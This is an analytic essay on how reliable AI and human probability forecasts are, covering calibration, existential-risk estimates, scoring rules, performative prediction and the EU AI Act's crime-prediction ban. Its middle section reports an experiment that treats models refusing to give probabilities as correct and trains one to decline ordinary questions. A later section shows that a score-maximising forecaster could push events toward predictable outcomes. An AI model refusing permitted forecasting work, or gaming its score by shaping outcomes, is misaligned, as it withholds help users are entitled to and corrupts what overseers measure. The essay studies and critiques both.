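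Adding the pay gap to the forecast fixes the problem here. Alexander describes a more general fix, in which a system estimates probabilities for every combination of the relevant facts and then changes only the fact in question. Ten yes/no facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for software. At least one company does something similar, but no studies show how well it works. The method fails if it leaves out a fact that matters.

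Nobody can rerun a real dispute without the vote, so the Forecasting Research Institute is studying causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Experiments on people allow a similar check. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, whose first round opens in December 2026, will collect forecasts of the results of randomised trials in social science. Its organisers cite recent work in which language models predicted the effects of survey experiments at least as well as people did. They also warn that models trained on published studies inherit publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish some kinds of results more readily than others. Success with survey experiments is encouraging, but a strike involves a few organisations bargaining with each other, which may be harder for models to predict than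 the average response to a questionnaire.

### Distant events

The contests mostly cover short horizons. Questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved between January and May, and Lu's took an average of 38 days. ForecastBench includes longer-term questions, but of the 90 market questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024, only 57 had resolved by August 2026. Questions with distant deadlines resolve last, so they are underrepresented among those 57.

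A ten-year forecast made by a 2026 system can't be scored until 2036, when newer systems will have replaced it. A user who trusts such a forecast is assuming that a system that forecasts well weeks ahead also forecasts well years ahead. This assumption is most plausible for events with a stable base rate, as strikes at a port might have over a decade, and least plausible for outcomes that depend on a chain of events with no close precedent.

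### The progress of AI itself

In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, that year, according to Alexander. On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, Live Science reported. Someone who should have prepared at any probability above 10% would have relied on the 5% forecast and not prepared.

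One miss proves little, but the misses tend to go in the same direction, which is worrying. Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Forecasts about AI forecasting show the same tendency. When GPT-4.5 was the best model on ForecastBench, Bastani and colleagues reported that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Lu's straight-line projection from past scores suggested that it would happen before May 2027. ForecastBench announced likely parity in July 2026, far sooner than Silver expected.

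Some experts do not think AI progress is a special problem for forecasters. A list of misses can also exaggerate the problem, because people remember surprises and several misses may have the same cause, such as one unexpectedly strong year. Still, a plausible reason for the errors is that good forecasters usually start from how things are and expect slow change. Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time." That advice helps with most questions but would lead to underestimates in a field that is changing quickly. A user who knows the direction of the error does not know how much to correct for it, so raising the 5% to 15% or to 40% would be a guess.

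### Where calibration is earned and where it is assumed

Whether the charity can treat a forecast as calibrated depends on the question and on what kind of system answers it.

| Question | Who answers | "The forecast is calibrated" is |
|---|---|---|
| Will the dock workers strike before 1 March? | A leading system with search | Mostly earned, through accuracy on similar questions |
| Will the dock workers strike before 1 March? | A chatbot without search | Assumed |
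| If the employer improves its offer, will they strike? | A leading system | Assumed |
| Would postponing the vote prevent a strike? | A leading system | Assumed |
| Will the port have closed by 2036? | A leading system | Assumed |
| Will AI operate most of the port's cranes by 2030? | A leading system | Doubtful, given past underestimates |

Even in the first row, the contests support calibration across many topics combined, not for port disputes specifically. A system's probabilities could be too high for strikes and too low for elections, and the errors could cancel out in its overall record. The charity could check by asking about every dispute it hears of and recording the outcomes, but with a few disputes a year, it would take decades to collect 320 forecasts near 30%. A company that runs a forecasting system for thousands of users could collect them much sooner.

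## Are there questions for which a probability means nothing?

Some critics argue that forecasters, however good, should not give probabilities for outcomes that nobody can predict better than a coin flip, or for events so unlike anything before them that there is no past record to take a base rate from.

### Share prices and coin flips

Whether a share's price will be higher in ten trading days is close to a coin flip, because news that clearly pointed to a rise would already have pushed the price up. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 frontier models this question about 40 cases, half of which ended in a rise. Each model played an analyst's assistant and could give the client a probability, search the web, or decline and explain that no analysis could reliably predict the outcome. Aggarwal treats declining as the right choice.

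| What the model saw | Gave a probability |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and an earlier one | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel belonging to something else | 3.5% |

In a separate test on 24 market events, Aggarwal replaced every figure on the panel with one from another date, which made the panel plausible but false. The models answered 24.5% of the time with a thin panel of a few figures, 37.6% with a full panel of real figures and 36.8% with the false one, so false figures raised the answer rate about as much as real ones.

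Three of the 12 models, all versions of Claude, account for most of this effect. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, answered 4.2% of the time with the thin panel and 62.5% with the full real one. Three other models answered nearly every time, whichever panel they were given. Four never answered, although one of them mostly produced output the scoring software could not read.

The models could recognise a coin flip if the prompt told them to check for one. When asked to judge first whether the outcome was knowable, they usually said it was not and then almost never answered. That instruction cut the answer rate with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%.

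### What counts as a mistake on a coin flip

Aggarwal counts any probability, even 50%, as a failure to decline. When he counted only forecasts at least 15 points from 50%, the full panel's failure rate fell from 54.0% to 7.5%. About six in seven of the probabilities were therefore between 35% and 65%, which is close to correct for a coin flip. A client who hears "52%" learns almost the same thing as one who hears that the outcome is unpredictable. Aggarwal also left phrases such as "50 = coin flip" out of the prompt because they suppressed the effect in pilot runs, so the result depends partly on whether the prompt presents 50% as an acceptable way to say that nobody knows.

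Even so, with the full panel the probabilities had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 for saying 50% every time. Small departures from 50% cannot explain such a poor score, because a forecast of 60% on a fair coin has an expected score of 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, only 0.01 worse. The larger problem was that the forecasts tended to favor the wrong outcome. When the models gave a rise a probability of 55% to 65%, the price rose only 35.3% of the time, and when they gave 35% to 45%, it rose 66.7% of the time. If we treat every forecast in the first group as 60%, the group scores 0.353 × 0.16 + 0.647 × 0.36 = 0.289. About a quarter of the excess over 0.250 comes from departing from 50%, and the rest comes from favoring the wrong outcome more often than the right one.

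If the outcomes were coin flips, prices should have risen about half the time in both groups. The models mostly followed recent price trends and agreed with one another on the direction 90% of the time, so their 257 forecasts provide far less evidence than 257 independent forecasts would. A likely explanation is that trends happened to reverse in the period Aggarwal tested. In another period, the same habit might have looked like skill. The experiment does show that some models treat worthless figures as weak evidence. Moving those forecasts back to 50% would correct the error just as well as declining to predict.

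A 50% forecast is no use to a client who wants to bet on the direction at even odds, but it might be useful to other people. If the chance of a dock strike really were 50%, the charity should reroute, because that is well above its 25% threshold. If the model declined to give a probability, the charity would rely on the 20% base rate and not reroute.

Besides share prices, Aggarwal ran the same kind of test on cryptocurrency, sports fixtures and whether it would rain ten days later. Of these additions, weather showed the largest effect. The full weather panel included a probability of rain from a set of computer forecasts. The test counted a model as failing if it was given 24% there and answered about 24%, although Aggarwal acknowledges that the model may have been behaving correctly.

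Aggarwal also trained a small model to decline unknowable questions, using 540 invented cases that mostly involved dice, coins, jars and timers. It then declined or searched on all 40 of the original cases with the full panel, and it could still work out whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now would ring before the hour. But the training cases also included questions such as whether the Hawks would beat the Foxes next week, with "decline" as the correct reply. A model that learned this well would probably decline to forecast the dock strike too. When the correct reply was an answer, the training examples used only two probabilities, 90% and 10%. As he says, this damages a model's ability to express calibrated uncertainty, so it would be a poor way to train a model that users also want to ask for probabilities such as 60%.

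### Events with no reference class

There is a record of past strikes, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no such record exists for human extinction caused by AI. They also argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of its probability.

A car insurer can justify a probability by counting accidents among similar drivers. Scientists can estimate the risk from a large asteroid by combining a record of thousands of small impacts with the physics relating impact energy to frequency. For extinction from AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. They also see no theory that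 could replace such a record. They call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers" because forecasters have only their own judgement to rely on.

Their main evidence is that the estimates differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about threats to humanity. The participants gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

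| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The form of the question can matter even more than who answers it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal quotes the institute's survey of 912 college graduates, whose median probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Experts might have given steadier answers than these members of the public. But if a number can change that much with the format, it is very weak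 evidence of what the person believes.

Even a large record of past events may not help us estimate the probability of an event far outside it. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the chance of a given death toll fell along a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorism will cause extinction within 50 years. The curve fits death tolls spanning about three powers of ten, and the calculation extends it by another seven. A slight bend in the curve could make the probability a thousand times lower.

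### Can a track record settle it?

When forecasters cannot explain a probability, people can sometimes trust it because of the forecasters' track record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that people could not use a track record to detect someone who exaggerates small risks. Forecaster F always gives the true probability. Forecaster G does the same, except that G gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each forecaster would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better log score, or about a trillion for the better Brier score.

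The numbers are so large because G's floor, ε = 0.01, affects only one question in a hundred, and makes little difference even there. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage in Brier score is

∫ (ε − p)² dp from 0 to ε = ε³/3 ≈ 0.0000003

Luck changes the scores by far more than that. Its effect on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the number needed to detect the advantage grows in proportion to 1/ε⁶, which is a trillion when ε is 0.01. Under the log score, the advantage is about ε²/4 and the number needed grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million for the same ε.

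However, the thought experiment has F and G forecasting different events, so most of the luck comes from one of them getting easier questions or kinder outcomes. If both forecast the same events, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is above 1%, and nearly all of that luck cancels out. The difference between their Brier scores then has a variance of only about ε⁴/3 per question. A 95% chance requires the average difference to be 1.645 standard errors above zero, which gives

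N ≈ 1.645² × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² = 1.645² × 3/ε² ≈ 81,000

Detecting exaggerated small risks with the log score takes about 108,000 questions. Only one in a hundred of those questions has a true probability below 1%, so a tester who could pick out the rare events would need about a thousand. Checking whether any of the events happen is simpler and takes fewer still. If someone gives 1% to 300 separate events and the 1% is right, the probability that none of them happens is about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Narayanan and Kapoor call the exaggeration of small risks "simply empirically undetectable", which is too strong as a general claim.

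For extinction, though, their conclusion holds. There are no 300 comparable events to check, and nobody could grade a forecast of extinction that came true. A forecaster's record on other questions would help only if accuracy on those questions carried over. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) found little sign that it does. By then, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and the correlations between accuracy on those questions and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. This is a limited test, because the questions were few and mostly about AI benchmarks, energy technology and weapons. Still, a policymaker who wanted to follow the most accurate forecasters would not have known whether to worry more or less.

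### What critics of the argument say

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on probabilities of extinction because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and they argue that nobody can supply such reasons for these numbers. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, misses this objection and attributes their position to a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief. They say they largely agree with Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, which defends giving probabilities to events that happen only once. They also accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and they do not ask forecasters to stop publishing. Their argument therefore gives a model little reason to decline when a user asks about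 extinction, but good reason to explain where its number comes from and how far informed people disagree.

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that people who reject probabilities still rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they favour policies that suit "a range of possible estimates". Hickman asks how much the risk would increase and what the range is. Her criticism is fair because a reader cannot tell which evidence would change a judgement expressed only in words.

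Hickman also argues that probabilities show what people expect to happen along the way. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, this person would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack and a one-in-a-thousand risk after it already imply a risk of at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate. (Hickman calls the change tenfold, and a tenfold rise would have been consistent.) The mistake supports her case better than the example does, because nobody could have found it if the estimates had been "negligible" and "more worried". A probability can therefore be useful for checking someone's reasoning even when it can never be checked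 against an outcome.

Her example of a successful forecast is less persuasive. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The community's forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while commentators were still confidently denying that it would. Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that a crowd can forecast an unusual event well, but the question resolved within months and past military build-ups provided some guidance. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for geopolitics.

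Hickman suggests that people who forecast AI progress accurately probably also have better models of its dangers. The institute's 2025 results are evidence against relying on this yet, because forecasters' accuracy was not correlated with their views on long-term risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They recommend policies, such as early-warning systems and whistleblower protection, that help or at least do no harm even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. If such a policy is cheap enough, nobody needs a probability to choose it, just as a shipper who can reroute for almost nothing should always do so. But policies can conflict. A government that rejects a measure costing 1 unit that would prevent a loss of 1,000 is acting as though the risk were below 0.1%, even if nobody has stated a figure. Narayanan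 and Kapoor can answer that nobody knows the costs either, and that a restriction might even increase the danger. That is a strong reason for a model not to recommend a policy from its probability alone.

### Climate experts who declined

Climate researchers had a similar dispute in 2001. The year before, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had produced 40 scenarios of 21st-century greenhouse-gas emissions without saying how likely each was. According to its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, researchers leave some things out because they lack knowledge, and the resulting uncertainty is "non-quantifiable and irreducible".

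In May 2001 the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that people had to assess how likely global warming was before they could combat it (*What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, Schneider 2001). Grübler and Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in July that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely (*Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, Grübler and Nakicenovic 2001).

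The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) sets out two positions on whether experts should assign probabilities. One side held that if they did not, decision-makers inevitably would, without the techniques experts use to control known biases. The other held that researchers did not know, or did not agree on, how the system worked, so experts' probabilities might misrepresent the uncertainty.

The first position describes a real danger. Suppose a port authority finds that 10 of the 40 scenarios would lead to flooding on its access road. It might easily conclude that the risk is 25%, but the scenarios were never presented as equally likely. A list without probabilities can lead readers to weight every item equally, much as "I don't know" can lead them to assume 50%.

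Grübler and Nakicenovic had a better case against assigning a probability to each scenario. A scenario is one detailed path among countless possible ones, so the probability that emissions will follow it exactly is practically zero. The scenarios also left out the effects of specific climate policies, so a probability for one of them would have been conditional on governments not adopting such policies, and nobody could have graded it once they did. An expert can still forecast whether global emissions will exceed a stated level in a stated year, which the port authority could use and other people could eventually check.

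Scenarios without probabilities are still useful for testing a plan. If a sea wall of a given height holds in all 40 scenarios and costs little more than a lower one, the authority can build it without knowing which scenario is likeliest. If each extra metre is expensive, the authority needs some idea of how likely the dangers are to decide which ones not to protect against.

### Giving a range

A forecaster who distrusts a single number could give a range instead. Alexander argues that this is unnecessary, because a probability describes the balance between outcomes and isn't meant to show how much anyone knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and someone who suspects a coin is biased but doesn't know in which direction would also give heads a 50% chance. People who want to know how much evidence supports a number can ask. But a chatbot's users may not think to ask, and a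 range would warn them that the evidence is limited.

Suppose the dock dispute is over automated cranes and the model finds two records that might apply. Strikes followed 10% of this union's past disputes and 30% of disputes over automation in other industries. The model could reply "10% to 30%". A shipper whose threshold for acting lies outside that range can decide without a more exact number, as with an "I don't know" that is known to mean 25% to 75%.

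The charity's threshold of 25% lies inside the range, so the charity needs another rule to decide, and reasonable rules lead to different choices. The table uses the charity's costs in thousands of dollars. Regret is the average loss from the chosen action minus the average loss from the better action, both calculated with the true probability.

| Rule | Reroute | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
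| Avoid the highest average loss in the range | 25 | 30 | Reroute |
| Avoid the highest regret in the range | 15 | 5 | Do nothing |
| Use the midpoint, 20% | 25 | 20 | Do nothing |

A model that gives only the range leaves the charity to choose the rule. That may be right when the charity has a strong view about how cautious to be. Otherwise it will probably pick the midpoint or the more alarming end, even though the model may have better reasons to favour one record over the other.

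If the forecaster can say how plausible each value in the range is, the weighted average is the natural single number to give. Narayanan and Kapoor note that scoring rules reward this average, but suggest that the median may be closer to what we mean by a person's true belief. The two can differ greatly for tiny risks. If someone thinks that one in a million, one in 10,000 and one in 100 are equally plausible, the median is 0.01% and the average is about 0.34%. The average is the right number for a decision based on average losses, because those losses rise in proportion to the probability. However, the average depends almost entirely on the highest value, and anyone who quotes it should say so.

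### Why no score can reward an honest range

A forecaster who has no such weights can honestly give only the range. In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2012), Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no rule that scores each forecast with a single number can be strictly proper for ranges. No such rule can make honest reporting the best strategy both for forecasters who have an exact probability and for those who have only a range.

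Two obvious ways to score a range give forecasters a reason to misreport what they believe. A grader might average the Brier scores of the two ends. The range from 10% to 30% would then score (0.81 + 0.49)/2 = 0.65 if the workers strike and (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05 if they don't. A forecast of 20% would score 0.64 or 0.04, which is lower, and therefore better, in both cases, so nobody would give the range. The grader might instead use whichever end is closer to the outcome, for a score of 0.49 or 0.01. Someone who believes the probability is 20% would then expect a score of 0.2 × 0.49 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.106 from reporting the range, compared with 0.16 from reporting 20%. A range from 0% to 100% would always get a perfect score.

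With the Brier score for exact forecasts, every other attempt fails in one of these two ways. Suppose a range receives a score of *a* if the event happens and *b* if it does not.

- If √a + √b is more than 1, any probability p between 1 − √a and √b beats the range whatever happens, because (1 − p)² is less than a and p² is less than b.
- If √a + √b is 1 or less, someone who believes the probability is exactly √b expects to do at least as well by giving the range as by telling the truth.

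The same reasoning applies to declining, which is like giving a range from 0% to 100%. Scoring a refusal as a 50% forecast gives penalties of a = b = 0.25, so √a + √b is exactly 1. A harsher penalty would make answering 50% better than declining for everyone, even people who have no idea, and a milder one would reward some people who do have a probability for declining. A developer therefore can't use a single score to train a model to decline exactly when it has no probability to give, and would need some other way to find out whether it has one.

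The proof does not show that ranges are meaningless or dishonest. Seidenfeld and colleagues also describe a rule that rewards honest ranges from forecasters who judge each option by its worst expected result. This rule compares forecasts in stages instead of by one number. But a grader who wants an ordinary leaderboard has to score a single probability and treat the range as separate information.

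A model can also give a range for something that people will later observe, such as its own updated estimate. It might put the chance of a strike at 20% and add that this will probably change to either 10% or 60% after the union's ballot. The charity can check that second forecast within weeks. The forecast is also useful immediately, because it shows that the charity should wait for the ballot result before booking its ships if the delay won't raise the price.

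## When can an accurate forecast do harm?

An accurate forecast can harm people by bringing about the event it describes, stopping them from insuring against it, leading the police to punish someone for a crime not yet committed, or helping a criminal choose a target. Warning users that the probability may be unreliable does not prevent these harms. Because the dangers remain however much the model knows, they are reasons to refuse rather than to abstain for lack of knowledge.

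### Forecasts that change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant may default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Forecasts of traffic and share prices can also change the outcome, because drivers and traders act on them.

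Suppose that a newspaper publishes a probability q that a certain bank will suffer a run, and that nervous depositors respond by withdrawing their money. In this made-up case, the chance of a run after the forecast is

0.1 + 0.8q

If nobody publishes a forecast, the chance is 10%. Publishing 10% raises it to 18%, and correcting the forecast to 18% raises the chance to 24.4%. Repeated corrections converge on 50%, the only forecast that stays right after depositors read it, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such a forecast a fixed point and treats it as the standard of honesty.

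If the newspaper published 50% for 100 banks like this one, about 50 would suffer runs, compared with about 10 if it had published no forecasts. Its record would still be perfectly calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that influence events in this way, yet whose predictions a computational test cannot distinguish from the true outcomes. A good track record therefore does not prove that the forecasts were harmless.

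Performative forecasts can also make themselves false. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts drastic public-health measures and then looks mistaken because the measures worked. Suppose the chance of a major outbreak is 60% without a forecast, and a public forecast lowers it by half the published figure. An expert who publishes 60% lowers the chance to 30%. If the expert then revises the forecast to 30%, people relax and the chance rises to 45%. Further revisions settle at 40%.

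In this case the honest forecast does good because it cuts the chance of an outbreak from 60% to 40%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that changing the outcome is sometimes the whole purpose of a prediction, as when a doctor predicts an illness in order to prevent it. If an official exaggerated and announced 100%, the chance would fall to 10%, but only until people stopped believing the announcements.

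### Why a proper score can reward the wrong forecast

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the event has the same probability whatever the forecaster says. If we put the bank's formula in place of that fixed probability, the expected Brier score becomes

(0.1 + 0.8q)(1 − q)² + (0.9 − 0.8q)q² = 0.1 + 0.6q − 0.6q²

Lower scores are better, and this expression is highest at q = 50%, where it equals 0.25. The honest forecast therefore has the worst expected score. The best expected score, 0.10, comes from forecasting either 0%, which leaves a 10% chance of a run, or 100%, which creates a 90% chance of one. A forecaster who cared only about the score would try to make the outcome as predictable as possible, and would have no reason to prefer avoiding a run to causing one.

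| | Chance with no forecast | Honest forecast | Forecast with the best Brier score | Chance after that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 10% | 50% | 0% or 100% | 10% or 90% |
| Outbreak | 60% | 40% | 42.5% | About 39% |

Switching to the log score does not solve the problem. It rules out forecasts of 0% and 100%, but the best-scoring forecasts for the bank are then about 4% and 96%, while the true chances given those forecasts would be 13% and 87%.

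Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this weakness. For each rule, in some situations with only one honest forecast, a dishonest one scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast between 0% and 100% is almost never honest. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For yes/no questions, a rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but only by rewarding accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

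A developer can avoid the problem by changing how the model learns instead of how it is scored. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest adjusting the forecast towards the outcome's probability while treating that probability as fixed, then repeating the process, as the newspaper did when it moved from 10% to 18%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that such retraining converges if forecasts affect outcomes weakly enough and the scoring function has a suitable shape. Training on past events also avoids the problem, because no forecast can change them.

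But an honest forecast may still do harm. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges on the forecast with the highest expected loss, as it does for the bank. There may also be several honest forecasts. In Oesterheld and colleagues' own bank example, depositors respond in a more complicated way, and 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. A newspaper that keeps correcting its forecast ends at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above. Both final forecasts would be honest and have an expected Brier score of 0.09.

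### Private answers and conditional forecasts

In the simple bank example, declining is better than publishing an honest forecast because it keeps the chance of a run at 10% instead of 50%. This assumes depositors were calm beforehand. If rumours had already convinced them that a run was 70% likely, and they reacted to the rumours as they would to a forecast, the chance would be 66%, and publishing the honest forecast would lower it to 50%. Declining can also start a panic if the newspaper comments on every other bank. It works best as a rule that is announced in advance and covers all banks, like Metaculus's rule against questions where the forecast could harmfully influence the event.

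A model can often avoid the choice by answering privately. A chatbot can safely tell one depositor "10%", because a single withdrawal hardly matters. It can also safely answer the charity, since neither the union nor the employer will change its plans because one charity asked about a strike. But a chatbot that gives a million depositors the same answer is in effect publishing a forecast, even though each conversation is private.

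A conditional forecast is more useful to someone who can decide whether to publish a forecast. The model could tell a bank regulator that the chance of a run is 10% if no forecast appears and 50% if an honest one does. Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier proposals to have an AI system predict what would happen in a world its prediction cannot influence. The regulator should keep the reply private, because depositors who read "10% if no forecast appears" might treat it as a forecast and raise the chance to 18%.

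### News that arrives before the insurance

A forecast can do harm without affecting the event. Suppose five small shippers each have $120,000 and each use a different port. A strike will close one of the five ports, each equally likely, and cost the shipper there $100,000. If the shippers agree to share the loss, each pays $20,000 and keeps $100,000 for certain. If, before they agree, a perfect forecast shows which port will close, the four shippers at the other ports have no reason to share, and the fifth bears the whole $100,000 loss.

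The average loss is $20,000 either way, but the shippers now face a risk that they could have shared. Suppose that each values a sum of money by its square root, a common way to represent dislike of risk. In thousands of dollars, an 80% chance of keeping 120 and a 20% chance of keeping 20 is then worth as much as a certain

(0.8 × √120 + 0.2 × √20)² ≈ 93.3

Each shipper would therefore pay up to about $6,700 to stop the forecast from appearing before they sign. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, concluded more generally that risk-averse people who have not yet traded would pay someone who knows the future not to reveal it. The theorem that free information cannot hurt on average still holds, but it assumes that the information leaves a person's options unchanged, and here the forecast removes the option of sharing the loss.

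Hirshleifer also explained that the conclusion applies most strongly when people can only trade risks with each other and cannot reduce the loss. It can fail when they can act on the news, because the benefit of acting may outweigh the lost insurance. The table shows the value of each shipper's position, in thousands of dollars, when nobody can reroute and when a shipper can avoid the strike by rerouting for $25,000.

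| | Nobody can reroute | Rerouting costs 25 |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Forecast before they sign | 93.3 | 114.8 |
| Forecast after they sign | 100 | 115 |

If the shippers can reroute, the forecast helps even if it arrives too early for them to share the cost. *The Two Faces of Information* models the same trade-off in a whole economy and shows when public information does more harm by weakening insurance than good by helping people protect themselves.

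Delaying the forecast is the best remedy, as the bottom row shows, because the shippers can insure first and use the forecast afterwards. A private forecast would be worse than a public one for everyone except the shipper who received it. If only one shipper learned that its port was safe, it could leave the agreement, and the others would have to cover the loss without its contribution.

Declining to predict would do little to help the charity in the real dispute. A fair premium to insure $100,000 against a strike is $20,000 before anyone knows about a vote, and $60,000 once the members have voted to authorise a strike. A chatbot can't keep the premium at $20,000 by keeping quiet about a public vote, because the insurer also follows the news. Hirshleifer's argument applies better to governments deciding when to release official forecasts than to a chatbot deciding whether to predict.

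### Predictions about individuals

The charity pays for the detour itself when it acts on a forecast, but when the police act on a forecast about a person, that person bears most of the harm. If the police detained everyone with a 60% risk of committing a burglary, then even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, 40 of every 100 people detained would not have committed one. The police can use the action threshold to justify such a policy only if they count the harm to those 40 people when they set it.

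*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang et al., 2023) questions the legitimacy of algorithms that make decisions by optimising predictive accuracy. A basic objection to using these algorithms on people is that they can accurately predict the wrong thing. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) argues that flawed data and the way developers formulate a problem can undermine the case for using a predictive tool at all.

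Crime records are one example. Suppose that 10% of residents in each of two districts commit an offence, but the police catch half of the offenders in one district and a fifth in the other. A tool trained on arrests would give people in the first district a 5% risk and people in the second a 2% risk. Those figures are calibrated for arrests, but they make residents of the first district look two and a half times as likely to offend. If the police then send more patrols there, they will make more arrests, and the forecast will seem even more justified.

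Accurate risk scores also don't show whether an authority's action would help, which is what the authority most needs to know. A high risk of reoffending does not show that a longer sentence would lower it, just as a strike vote does not show that postponing the vote would prevent a strike. The people concerned also have little chance to defend themselves, because a defendant who could dispute a witness placing him at the scene cannot dispute that people of his age with his address often reoffend.

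### What the EU bans

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some of these predictions no matter how accurate they are. Article 5(1)(d) forbids companies and authorities to market, put into service for this purpose, or use an AI system that assesses a person's risk of committing a criminal offence "based solely on" profiling (automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone) or an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban exists because the law should judge people on what they have done, not on what an AI system predicts.

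The ban is narrower than its reputation as a ban on predictive policing suggests.

| What the police want to predict | Does Article 5(1)(d) ban it? |
|---|---|
| Whether a person will commit a burglary, from age, address and personality alone | Yes |
| Whether a suspect was involved in a burglary, to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to it | No |
| Which streets will have burglaries, without profiling individuals | No |
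| Whether a person will commit an administrative offence | No |
| Whether a company will commit fraud | No, unless the system targets specific people |

Adding a token fact to the profile does not exempt a developer from the ban, because the European Commission's guidelines require any additional element to be real, substantial and meaningful. The ban mainly applies to the police and organisations acting for them, but it can also cover a private company with a legal duty to assess such risks, for example a bank that must screen its customers for money laundering. It does not cover systems used exclusively for national security, and it probably does not cover a parent who asks a chatbot whether a babysitter will steal.

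The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it have applied only since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Most member states that took part in the report's consultation saw no need yet to change the list of prohibited practices and said they had too little experience to judge how well it worked. A year after the ban began, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action under any of the Act's prohibitions.

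In July 2026 the EU amended the Act but left the ban on crime prediction unchanged (Council of the European Union, 2026). The amendment postpones the rules for many "high-risk" systems until 2 December 2027. Those rules require safeguards such as human oversight, and will cover tools that predict individual offending but fall just outside the ban. Until then, the Act allows such tools without those safeguards, although data-protection law still applies.

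Critics of a ban can argue that a judge who has no risk score still predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, perhaps less accurately. The Dutch probation service's use of an algorithm called OxRec weakens this argument. The service used OxRec about 44,000 times a year, and an investigation found that it misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases and relied on outdated data. This error rate does not show that probation officers would have done better by themselves. But a judge has to give reasons that a defendant can challenge on appeal, which is an advantage even when the judge is no more accurate.

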